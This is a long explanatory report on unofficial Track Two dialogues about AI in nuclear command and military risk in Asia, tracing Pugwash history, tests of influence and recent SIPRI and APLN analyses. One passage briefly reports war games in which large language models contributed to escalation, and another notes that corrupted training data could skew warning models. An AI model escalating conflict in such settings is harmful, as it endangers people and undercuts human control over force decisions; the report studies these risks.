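# Track Two dialogue on nuclear and military AI risk in Asia, and its effect on official policy

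## What Track Two dialogue is and which military AI risks it discusses

Track Two dialogues are unofficial meetings where scholars, retired officers and former diplomats from rival states discuss issues that divide their governments, without speaking for them. In Asia, several of these dialogues have discussed artificial intelligence (AI), particularly how it may affect the control of nuclear weapons, decisions in a crisis and conventional war. Their organisers hope that what the experts agree on will eventually reach governments and armed forces.

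### Official and unofficial talks

Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, introduced the terms Track One and Track Two in print in a 1981 *Foreign Policy* article written with William Davidson. Track One was official diplomacy between governments. Track Two was "unofficial, non-structured interaction", and it rested on the optimistic assumption that adversaries will respond to good will and reasonableness. Montville's 2006 retrospective, *Track Two Diplomacy*, also gives a more sober definition that he worked out in 1987. Under that definition, unofficial talks help leaders by exploring solutions out of public view, without bargaining for advantage, and do not replace official relations. Nuclear experts who use the term today mostly mean something like the 1987 version.

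Analysts later added the term Track 1.5 for unofficial talks that serving officials or officers also attend in a private capacity. In practice, the tracks are hard to separate. Many Chinese research institutes belong to ministries or the armed forces, so a Chinese scholar at a Track Two meeting may well report to a superior at home. Talks can also change track. Montville cites the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began with a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative and ended as formal diplomacy.

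The typical participant is a former official who still knows people in office. Susan Shirk, for instance, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, founded the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, which from 1993 brought together participants from China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas. Private foundations pay for much of this work, and governments sometimes pay too. The German foreign ministry, for example, funded the research and workshops for *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

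Most meetings run under a rule of non-attribution, usually the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. A retired general can then suggest a concession, or admit a weakness in his own country's doctrine, without a newspaper reporting it the next day as a change of policy. The rule also makes the results harder to judge. If an idea from a meeting appears in a government statement two years later, outsiders can seldom find out who passed it on to the government.

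Some groups publish joint reports with agreed recommendations. Others compile glossaries, because a seemingly simple English term may have no good equivalent in Chinese, or too many. Simulated crises are also common. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a workshop of this kind in Washington in 2025. Its report, *Separating the hype from reality* (2025), lists academics, company staff, officials, officers and civil society groups among the participants. They worked through scenarios of how AI in nuclear command might affect deterrence over five years, using a technical primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, as their common text. The workshop's purpose was more analysis than diplomacy, but dialogues between rivals use the same tools. The private briefings that participants give officials after going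 home may be the most important product, though the least visible.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, networks and procedures by which a state controls its nuclear weapons. The American system is by far the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, from satellites to telephone lines, which successive governments added over decades. The whole system serves the "always/never" requirement that the weapons must always be ready when the president orders a launch and must never go off by accident or without that order.

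Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars later pick up the missile and track it. Warning staff compare the data from both. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this method "dual phenomenology". Because the two sources are independent and work on different physical principles, a fault in one kind of sensor is less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

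If the systems identify an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, who describe what seems to be coming. The head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, explains the options, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The president alone decides whether to order a launch. According to Brookings (2020), the president gives the order using the "football", a case with communication tools and a codebook that a member of the armed forces keeps nearby, and confirms his or her identity with codes from the "biscuit", which the president carries. Command posts then send the order to missile crews, bombers and submarines by landline, satellite or relay aircraft, and the crews launch.

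An intercontinental missile arrives in less than thirty minutes. Detection, assessment and transmission take up part of that time, leaving the president only minutes to decide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that some experts see the greatest danger in combining a single decision-maker with the option to launch on warning.

Other states arrange matters differently and disclose far less. Even the term shifts: Su and colleagues point out that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software of command systems, while the American definition takes in the whole infrastructure. Still, every such system has to warn leaders of an attack and carry out their orders, and AI could enter at almost any point between the two:

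- In early warning, a program could separate a real launch from clutter in satellite and radar data.
- In intelligence analysis, it could search images and intercepted signals for signs that an enemy is readying its forces.
- A decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or suggests options to a commander who still decides, could prepare the choices that a leader hears.
- In communications, it could reroute messages around broken links.
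- In delivery vehicles, the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry the warheads, it could navigate and guide.

Su and colleagues accept that AI's faster processing might detect an attack sooner and so give leaders longer to respond. But software can also report an attack that is not there (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge for himself that the alarm was a malfunction. Machine learning also needs examples to train on, and there have been very few nuclear crises. Operators often cannot tell why a model reached its result, and an enemy who corrupts the training data may skew that result without anyone noticing. Su and colleagues also cite war games in which large language models contributed to escalation,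 although the main experiment dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about today's models.

It is hard to tell how far any state has gone. Several have explored AI for early warning, but Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and the new warning systems that China is building or that India reportedly wants to buy. American commanders are more open about their intentions. General Anthony Cotton, when he was head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a human "in the loop".

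*Human control* is the principle that people, not machines, decide on the use of force, above all of nuclear weapons. It is the idea on which governments have found it easiest to agree. In November 2024, as Cortino and Murphy record, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. The American nuclear policy review of 2022, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. This commitment extends to the information behind a launch decision, while the 2024 wording covers only the decision. The difference matters because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without questioning it. A leader who keeps full authority but sees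 only what the software has selected satisfies the 2024 wording, but may not have meaningful control. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in late 2026 that governments had found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own, but had still made no formal commitment to renounce one.

### AI outside the nuclear system

Much of the danger comes from AI outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Conventional and cyber forces can threaten nuclear ones, and AI may make them better at it. Promises about who gives the launch order do not address this danger. Su and colleagues cite two examples. A 2024 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors could expose the submarines that carry American missiles. In 2018, researchers at Tsinghua University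 in Beijing described Chinese and Russian worries that the United States would learn to track mobile missile launchers.

Both cases bear on *strategic stability*, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or race to build more weapons. For instance, a state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait before responding to an uncertain warning. If it loses that trust, it may build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner. Chinese and American experts have sometimes meant different things by the phrase "strategic stability", which has slowed their dialogues somewhat.

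*Entanglement* is the sharing of networks, satellites or sites by nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. For example, the American AEHF communications satellites carry messages for both, so an enemy who disabled them to win a conventional battle would also cut one of the links to the nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyber intrusions might also look like an attack on nuclear capabilities, and might be blamed on the wrong attacker.

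A related risk is *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict grows beyond what either side intended through misreading, accident or haste. During fighting in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had an interest in making the episode sound alarming, and both governments took steps to avoid escalation. The missiles reportedly had AI-based guidance, but their speed, the short distance and the choice of target would have created most of the danger without it. AI could add to such a danger, mainly because a side with only seconds to decide might be tempted to hand part of the judgment to a machine.

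Participants in Track Two meetings usually propose *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary steps that make a state's intentions clearer to others. For example, a state can tell its neighbour the date and impact area of a missile test so that the neighbour doesn't have to wonder whether the launch is an attack. Software is harder to count than missiles, and its tests are harder to see, so experts have had to ask what the equivalent of a test notice would be for software.

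### Asia and official nuclear diplomacy in 2026

Four states in East and South Asia have nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and that North Korea has possibly 60. Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026) relays estimates of 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan. Russia borders the region, and the United States has bases and allies in it. The region's nuclear rivalries overlap. India plans against Pakistan but now also designs long-range missiles to reach all of China, and American planners who once measured their arsenal only against Russia's now consider China's too.

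Official talks have not kept up. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January, but they hold no regular official talks about their nuclear forces, and neither do India and China or the United States and North Korea. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Donald Trump rejected a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits, his secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that would include China, and by December no negotiations with either country had begun. In May, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without a final document for the third time in a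 row.

The only surviving standing forum is the P5 process, in which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain have discussed nuclear matters since 2010. India, Pakistan and North Korea are not members. The Arms Control Association judges that the process has produced no tangible results on arms control.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed a four-point declaration, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026). In the last point they repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words the P5 had already endorsed in 2022, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration sets no date or format for the dialogue and does not mention AI. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, interviewed in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's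 Summit* (2026), thought that China had avoided committing itself to a three-way nuclear negotiation that it considers unfair. The dialogue is so far only promised, but the promise has some value because a dialogue needs an agenda and experts have spent years drafting items for one.

Perry World House sees more room for agreement on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on most other issues in either field. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would still have time to shape how they use it, and that negotiators could refer to commercial testing standards that are already partly public. The centre is starting a project to look for such agreements, which gives it a reason to be hopeful. But governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new. The lack of official talks gives Track Two meetings more to do, but it also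 means fewer officials are in negotiations where they could use the results.

Before an idea from a Track Two meeting can change military practice, experts must agree on it, officials must hear it, and governments must state it publicly and set up a procedure for it. Armed forces must then practise that procedure. How far have ideas from the Asian dialogues progressed through these steps, and how much of that progress would have happened without the dialogues?

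## How unofficial talks can influence governments, and the Cold War evidence

Scholars of unofficial diplomacy use the word *transfer* for the movement of ideas or relationships from an unofficial dialogue into official decisions. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist who spent decades running workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, thought that transfer involved a trade-off in choosing participants. People far from power can change their minds freely at a workshop but have little influence afterwards, while serving officials have influence but arrive with a government line to defend. Kelman therefore preferred people in between, such as advisers, members of parliament, editors and retired officers. Even they could lose the trust of colleagues at home if they became too friendly with the other side.

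Ronald Fisher, a psychologist in the same tradition, edited *Paving the Way* (2005), a collection of cases in which such workshops had contributed to peacemaking. Fisher picked cases where transfer seemed to have worked, so the book is good evidence of how transfer happens but not of how often. Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who has organised talks between Indians and Pakistanis, discusses the practical side of transfer in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015). Organisers do best if they decide early who should receive the results and invite people who can reach those recipients.

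### Routes into government

Unofficial talks influence a government most directly when a participant takes office. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended a meeting of Soviet and Western scientists in Moscow in late 1960, and within two months both had jobs in the Kennedy White House. Henry Kissinger met Soviet scientists as a Harvard professor in the 1960s and negotiated with Soviet diplomats as national security adviser from 1969. Organisers can't count on this, but they can improve their chances by inviting former officials from more than one political party.

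Participants who stay outside government can still brief officials. Their influence depends largely on whether the official has a decision to make. For example, a briefing on missile warning will get more attention a month before a summit than a year after one.

Sponsorship can also bring unofficial talks to a government's attention, because when a ministry pays for a dialogue, someone there usually has to read the report. But the money also gives the ministry leverage over the experts. *Track 2 Diplomacy* (Job, 2003), a study of Asia-Pacific dialogues in the 1990s, found that participants in virtually every country depended on government funding, which left them vulnerable to the priorities of each new minister.

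Experts can also supply wording for joint statements. An official drafting one needs language that the other government will not reject, and a group that has debated the wording in both languages for two years may already have it.

The slowest route is a change in what experts in a country take for granted. Once most specialists regard a practice as dangerous, ministers will usually hear that view when they ask for advice. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist whose work Job discusses, suggested that such changes happen best in small, informal groups that work by consensus. He also distinguished persuasion, in which a government comes to believe a new idea, from social influence, in which it goes along with the idea to win approval or avoid criticism. Both kinds of government may say the same things in public, but one that has not been persuaded has less reason to keep its word when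 nobody is watching.

### Closeness to officials

All these routes work better when experts are close to officials, but the closer experts get to a government, the more easily it can direct them. Herman Kraft, a political scientist from the Philippines, called this the "autonomy dilemma" in 2000.

In some of the countries Job studied, every Track Two participant worked for the government. One regular participant told Job that even people who began with a personal view would "invariably then spout the party line". Governments also kept subjects off the agenda, as China did with Taiwan and the South China Sea. Rüland (2002) credited the Asian dialogues with helping to shape a shared security identity, but said one of their flaws was being so close to governments. Meetings of government employees may still be useful because each side can learn why the other holds its position, but any agreement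 they reach may only mean that their governments already agreed.

*When does track two matter?* (Capie 2010) is the most sceptical study of the Asian record. Capie examined the two best-established expert networks in East Asia, using interviews, documents and his own observation of meetings. He found little evidence that they had brought about the institutional changes other scholars credited to them, and persuasive evidence that their influence on governments had declined. A 2009 postscript to Job's chapter, written with Avery Poole, reports an apparent sevenfold rise in Track Two events in the region within a few years of 1999. That count covers far more than Capie's two networks, and the postscript attaches caveats to the data. Still, the region seems to have been holding many more meetings while its leading networks were losing influence, so the number of meetings is a poor measure of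 their effect.

Capie argues that scholars had neglected *scope conditions*, the circumstances unofficial networks need in order to spread a policy, however good their ideas are. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee success. Job's history of the early 1990s suggests what they might be. Asian economies were growing and Cold War hostility was fading, so governments were open to new institutions, and a small, cohesive group of experts was ready with proposals. By the end of the decade, after the Asian financial crisis, the consensus among those elites was weakening.

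*Talking to the Enemy* (Kaye, 2007), a RAND Corporation study, suggests that the success of unofficial talks also depends partly on progress in official ones. It examined whether dialogues on arms control and regional security had made participants think more cooperatively, and whether their ideas had then reached the wider society or official policy. South Asian dialogues did somewhat better than Middle Eastern ones, partly because the lack of progress in official Arab–Israeli talks had held back the unofficial ones too. This counts against the common argument that Track Two matters most when official talks have broken down, and it is a bad sign for nuclear dialogues in Asia, where official talks are scarce. Governments have had less time to settle into fixed positions on AI, so experts may have a better chance of influencing policy there.

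### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Advocates of Track Two often cite the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. The first took place in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, a businessman, paid for the conference. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other place to discuss nuclear policy together. Smaller private meetings grew out of the conferences, including those of a Soviet–American study group on disarmament.

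In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles, which intercept incoming warheads. Several American scientists came to believe that these defences would make nuclear war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. If one side attacks with everything, 800 warheads get through. If those destroy 800 of the victim's warheads on the ground, the victim can reply with only 200, and the attacker's defence might stop them all. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to strike first. Defences would also speed up the arms race, because the cheapest way to beat them is to build more warheads.

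Two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. According to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, the Soviet scientists did not at first accept the idea of deterrence based on mutual vulnerability, and the Americans had to work hard to persuade them. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, was deeply sceptical in January but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal meetings with Americans. The evidence for this comes from two American scientists who met him before and after his view changed. They had reason to remember their own arguments as persuasive, but the evidence is good enough to accept that the change happened.

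The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that nuclear experts' special position explained how the argument got from Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories and models instead of experience. The American specialists who produced these formed what Adler called an *epistemic community*, a network of experts with shared beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. In Adler's account, their ideas first shaped American policy, then spread to the Soviet Union and were finally written into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. His reasoning may also apply to AI in nuclear command, where leaders again have little experience.

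Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, looked for the links on the Soviet side. He gained access to the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. Pugwash scientists and their superiors in the Academy had personal connections to the political leadership, which followed their meetings. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official opposed them, and the dispute came to the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a session of the bilateral study group. Evangelista found little direct evidence of a scientist making the case to Leonid Brezhnev or Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, though such conversations may well have left no record.

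Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials. At Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told Kosygin that missile defences would fuel the arms race. Kosygin angrily rejected the idea, more than three years after the Udaipur meeting. In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence. In June 1968, within days of a Senate vote to keep funding it, the Soviet foreign minister said that Moscow was ready to discuss limits. The American system gave the Soviet Union a reason to want a treaty, regardless of what its scientists thought of deterrence theory.

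Soviet leaders had financial and technical reasons to sign as well. Interceptors were expensive and worked badly, and the system around Moscow had fallen well short of its designers' hopes. If Soviet leaders had already concluded that an effective defence was out of reach, they gave up little by signing. Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted an arms control agreement with Washington.

American politics also mattered. In August 1969 the Senate saved the missile defence programme only by the vice-president's casting vote, and President Richard Nixon could not count on Congress to pay for a larger one. The historian James Cameron notes that the 1972 agreements closely fitted the ideas of Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control. But in *The Double Game* (2018), Cameron describes presidents who used the language of nuclear strategy in public while holding rather different convictions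 in private. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. Because so many people wanted the treaty for different reasons, it would probably have had a fair chance without Pugwash.

There is strong evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds. Those scientists plausibly made the American argument familiar in Moscow before official negotiations began in 1969, which made agreement easier. Whether this was decisive depends mostly on whether Soviet leaders still hoped their own technology could provide a working defence. If they did, they needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists could offer one; otherwise, they would probably have signed anyway. The surviving records don't show which was the case.

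American scientists had already worked out the idea at home, and it reached the other side through the Pugwash meetings. This is some evidence against the claim that Track Two is valuable mainly for producing new proposals.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Historians know more about Pugwash than anyone is likely to learn soon about dialogues in Asia. They have had half a century to study it, and could draw on several memoirs and on Russian archives that were partly open for a period. Comparable Chinese, Indian and Pakistani records are closed, and the non-attribution rule covers the meetings themselves.

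Much of the available testimony comes from people with a stake in whether the talks are judged to have influenced governments. Organisers know the meetings best, but they also need to raise money for future ones. One of Evangelista's most valuable documents is a September 1972 report in which Millionshchikov reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash for the Academy's leadership. He was trying to justify continued government support, so he had reason to stress the results. Clavarino, one of the reviewers in the 2019 forum, observes that Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, wrote many of the works about it.

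Officials may also arrive at an idea by themselves or get it from allies, consultants or newspapers. They seldom say where they found it and may not remember. Governments sometimes influence the participants in unofficial talks, too. The Chinese government controlled its Pugwash delegation and used it to pursue state interests, and Clavarino concludes from this case that historians should study how regimes affect scientists as well as how scientists affect governments. A Chinese expert who repeats an American proposal may have been persuaded by it, or may equally have permission to float a position that Beijing has already chosen.

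The hardest problem in judging whether unofficial talks changed policy is that nobody can observe how the 1960s would have gone without Pugwash. Comparing years or countries with and without dialogues doesn't help much, because governments tend to let their experts meet when they already want better relations, and that desire may also explain the later agreement. Scholars also study famous successes more than forgotten meetings, so the published record probably makes ideas from such talks seem to reach official policy more often than they do.

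### Stages of uptake and tests of influence

In a 2001 evaluation that Job summarises, Sheldon Simon judged an Asia-Pacific network by whether it produced new concepts, caught decision-makers' attention, interested the public and made proposals that stayed in circulation. A dialogue could meet all four criteria without changing any decisions. Measuring uptake in five stages is more demanding because it follows an idea through to what armed forces do.

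| Stage | What counts as evidence | The missile defence case |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | Participants from rival states support the same idea | By 1967 leading scientists on both sides favoured limits |
| Officials hear it | Someone with a part in the decision receives the idea | Soviet officials attended a study group session in December 1967 |
| Governments say it | A government commits itself in public | In June 1968 Moscow declared itself ready to discuss limits |
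| Governments set up a procedure | Officials must follow a rule or use a channel | The 1972 treaty capped each side at two sites and created a commission to handle complaints |
| Armed forces practise it | Purchases, deployments, training or tests change | Neither side built a nationwide defence, and the United States closed its only site in 1976 |

The last row needs some caution because the treaty mostly ruled out something that was not about to happen. By 1972 neither government had near-term plans for a defence that could stop a full-scale attack. The same may be true of a promise about AI, since an armed force that never intended to let software launch a nuclear weapon can promise not to do so without changing anything.

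The stages record how far an idea has progressed but not what caused its progress. Five tests can help identify the cause in each Asian case. The order of events is the easiest to check, since a dialogue cannot be the source of an idea that officials had already published. Another test is whether any participant had access to someone involved in the decision. Testimony from officials is strongest when they took no part in the dialogue and have nothing to gain by praising it.

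Matching wording is good evidence of influence only if the phrase is unusual. American nuclear policy already contained a commitment to keep a human "in the loop" in 2022, so the same words in another government's later statement are weak evidence of where that government got them. Soviet negotiators came to justify limits in terms of strategic stability, but they may have done so because the Americans liked to hear it. The last test is whether the government would have acted anyway for other reasons, such as cost, technical failure, domestic politics or a wish for a successful summit.

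The missile defence case easily meets the tests of timing and access, but there is little testimony, most of it comes from people with a stake in the matter, and the rival explanations remain strong. No Asian dialogue on AI has opened its records to the same extent, so it would be unfair to demand proof of influence. About the most convincing case that current evidence allows would have the right order of events, a known route to officials, distinctive shared wording and no better explanation.

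### Arguments for and against Track Two

R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, both former American officials, have taken part for seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University. They made the case for such talks in July 2026 on a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman argued that experts can explore where two countries' policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". Officials can then use some of the results and ignore the rest. They need the help because people in government have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies. Edelman claimed only that the two governments share some interests, not that they trust each other. He conceded that Track Two can never claim better access than official diplomacy, but hoped that it would contribute better ideas.

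The point about time is convincing because it doesn't rest on anyone's memory of having been influential. Deniability makes the results harder to judge, because a government can adopt an idea without acknowledgement. Hass added that progress is uneven, with meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then sudden steps forward. The 1960s looked much like that, but an organiser can use the same argument to excuse any number of years without results.

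*When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*, by a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives a more concrete example. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, has helped since 2018 to organise a Chinese–American dialogue on protecting civilian nuclear material and facilities. Participants met in Beijing in July 2026, at a training centre that the two governments had built together when relations were better. They agreed that humans must stay in the loop at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency needs money and authority to govern such use. One of the Chinese co-organisers is a state nuclear security centre, so the Chinese state was in effect represented. The meeting shows that experts can still agree and that some officials can hear them. NTI's article gives no example of a government acting on the July conclusions,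 though it appeared only two months after the meeting.

Officials have often dismissed unofficial talks. According to Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces*, institutions in both Moscow and Washington regarded the scientists as "amateurs". Job quotes a complaint from South Asia about "well-intentioned people wasting their time and ours", and Hass said he had met scepticism both in government and since leaving it. Other objections are stronger. Job reports criticism that the Asian meetings kept repeating the same topics and that the same people attended for decades. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, warned in a discussion of Myanmar and North Korea that Track Two cannot replace decisive political action. A government may also use talks for its own purposes. The Soviet government, for example, hoped that Pugwash would spread its propaganda.

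Another risk is that an idea reaches official talks too soon, as Lindsay Rand (2024) argues in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*. In July 2024, diplomats met in Geneva to prepare for the next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nearly every side called for more discussion of AI. Rand feared that their stalled diplomacy would hold back the discussion of AI, while many hoped that a shared interest in reducing AI risks would revive that diplomacy. For instance, a state might refuse to discuss AI in nuclear command until its rival gave up certain missiles, arguing that those missiles forced it to decide so fast. Russia had already refused arms control talks with the United States because of the war in Ukraine. Vague discussion could also exaggerate what AI can do and so encourage an arms race.

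Rand proposed a separate forum with AI specialists present and narrow topics, such as the use of AI to analyse satellite images when checking compliance with a treaty. It would leave command and control until later because the subject was too contentious to start with. Yet three months later, at a bilateral meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or set up a procedure, and so avoided most of the disputes that Rand had in mind. A separate forum does not guarantee progress either. Rand's model for the forum, a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, had still not agreed by 2024 on what an autonomous weapon is. Rand concluded that experts should begin with narrower terms and with shared methods for testing what an AI system can do in a particular task.

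## How expert workshops have mapped AI and nuclear risk in Asia

Experts were working on the risks of AI in nuclear command several years before presidents discussed them. SIPRI held regional workshops and published three volumes based on them, covering the Euro-Atlantic region and East Asia in 2019 and South Asia in 2020. A general report followed in June 2020. These publications all appeared before ChatGPT, when military AI mostly meant software that recognised patterns in images and sensor data.

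A research programme of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) and a dialogue between Chinese and European experts have since covered much of the same ground. Only the China–Europe meetings are Track Two in the strict sense. Four researchers wrote SIPRI's October 2025 report after consulting officials and other experts, and APLN publishes papers by individuals. Readers mostly have to compare the experts' separate writings to find out whether they agree.

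### SIPRI's account of the risks

Su and colleagues searched official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing, mainly from the nine nuclear-armed states, for fears that rivals share, which might support common rules. They sorted the risks by whether AI affects non-nuclear weapons, the forces that must survive a first strike, or nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

Much of the trouble in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) arises because a warning system that rarely misses an attack will usually raise more false alarms. A state that fears stealthy missiles will worry more about missing an attack, and may add automation faster than it can test it. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar whom Su and colleagues cite, expected leaders in an emergency to doubt the output of software whose workings they could not see. Western writers more often worry that people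 will trust the machine too much, and both could happen in the same crisis.

AI could make retaliatory forces less secure even if it is not used in command systems. A state that no longer trusts its mobile missiles to survive may add launchers or plan to fire on warning, before the incoming warheads land, and firing on warning makes faster software attractive. Su and colleagues find parts of this sequence in Asia. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, said in 2020 that China could react within minutes and retaliate before enemy weapons landed. Some analysts see a similar shift in India, which now keeps Agni missiles in canisters that let crews fit the warheads in advance. Pakistan has worked on missiles with several warheads each, partly to get past Indian defences that use AI. But a retired colonel's remark and inferences from missile storage are weak evidence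 of official doctrine, and both China and India still have a policy of no first use.

The best-documented example of AI in non-nuclear weapons comes from outside Asia. In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine used AI-guided drones to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers, so a state without nuclear weapons hit parts of a nuclear arsenal. Su and colleagues speculate that if Japan lost faith in American protection, it might seek ways to disrupt an enemy's nuclear command. China or North Korea would probably see that as a threat, and North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for pre-emptive use even against a non-nuclear state. In an earlier paper, SIPRI (2025) said that an opaque recommendation from a decision-support system can bias a commander towards acting, even in a purely conventional battle.

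AI seems mostly to make old dangers worse. At a Pugwash conference in 2025, a working group on Asia discussed how a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear. *Working Group 3* (Niu, Ikegami and colleagues, 2025), which does not mention AI, records that participants thought inadvertent escalation was the more likely route, through attacks on dual-use systems or accidental attacks on NC3.

Su and colleagues also tried to establish what governments mean by human control. A system with a human "in the loop" waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. Governments have been much more specific about autonomous conventional weapons. A 2024 United Nations report on talks about these weapons lists what operators must be able to do, and no comparable list exists for nuclear forces. Operators must be able, for example, to limit the targets,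 area and duration of an attack, change the mission, and switch the system off.

Such a list could start from how each state says it would decide to use nuclear weapons. India published an outline of its process in 2003. Only a political council can authorise nuclear use, an executive council gives it information and advice, and a cabinet committee reviews targeting and alert procedures. A promise to keep the political council's decision under human control would not settle whether software could draft the executive council's advice.

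Some officials from non-nuclear states object to the principle itself. They fear that insisting on a human decision makes human use of nuclear weapons look legitimate. Because of such objections, the United States left the phrase out of a declaration on military AI that it asked other states to support in 2023.

Su and colleagues propose, among other things, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Experts think no such system is in operation, so most governments would give up little by agreeing. Russia, which is reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, might be an exception. Su and colleagues also suggest rules of behaviour, modelled on the 1972 agreement by which the American and Soviet navies tried to avoid incidents at sea. These rules could apply to the use of AI to hunt submarines. Australia, Britain and the United States have tested this on sonar data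 to track Chinese submarines. Such rules would do more than the ban, but navies would have to accept limits on something they want to do.

### Two Indian views of AI and deterrence

APLN is a Seoul-based network of more than 180 political, military, diplomatic and academic figures from 24 countries. Its *Are Disruptive Technologies Reshaping the Asia-Pacific?* (2026) introduces a new programme on military AI, hypersonic missiles, cyber vulnerabilities, space-based warning, conventional precision missiles and nuclear safeguards. Each author writes in a personal capacity, so the papers are not joint findings.

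In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026), Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear specialist in New Delhi, describes four ways AI could weaken deterrence. It could help an attacker find and destroy nuclear forces. It could make leaders doubt their own command systems, for instance through a deepfake of a national leader threatening nuclear war. It could make a rival look more capable than it is. And it could speed up a conflict until no time remains for diplomacy. To show the value of delay, Sethi cites the Cuban missile crisis, when President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

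Sethi also explains why deterrence may still hold. An attacker must expect to destroy nearly all of the other side's warheads. If a state has 100 warheads and an AI-assisted first strike destroys 95, the remaining five could still destroy five cities, and the attacker can't be sure in advance that only five will remain. This is a good answer to the claim that AI will soon make a first strike safe for the attacker. But Sethi accepts that the prospect of losing 95 warheads may still frighten the defender into keeping them ready for immediate launch.

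Sethi's remedies include an air gap, meaning no electronic connection, between the launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. States could also forbid the use of AI to draw up options for leaders. She concedes that nobody could verify such measures, but thinks that states could adopt them unilaterally and disclose some of what they had done.

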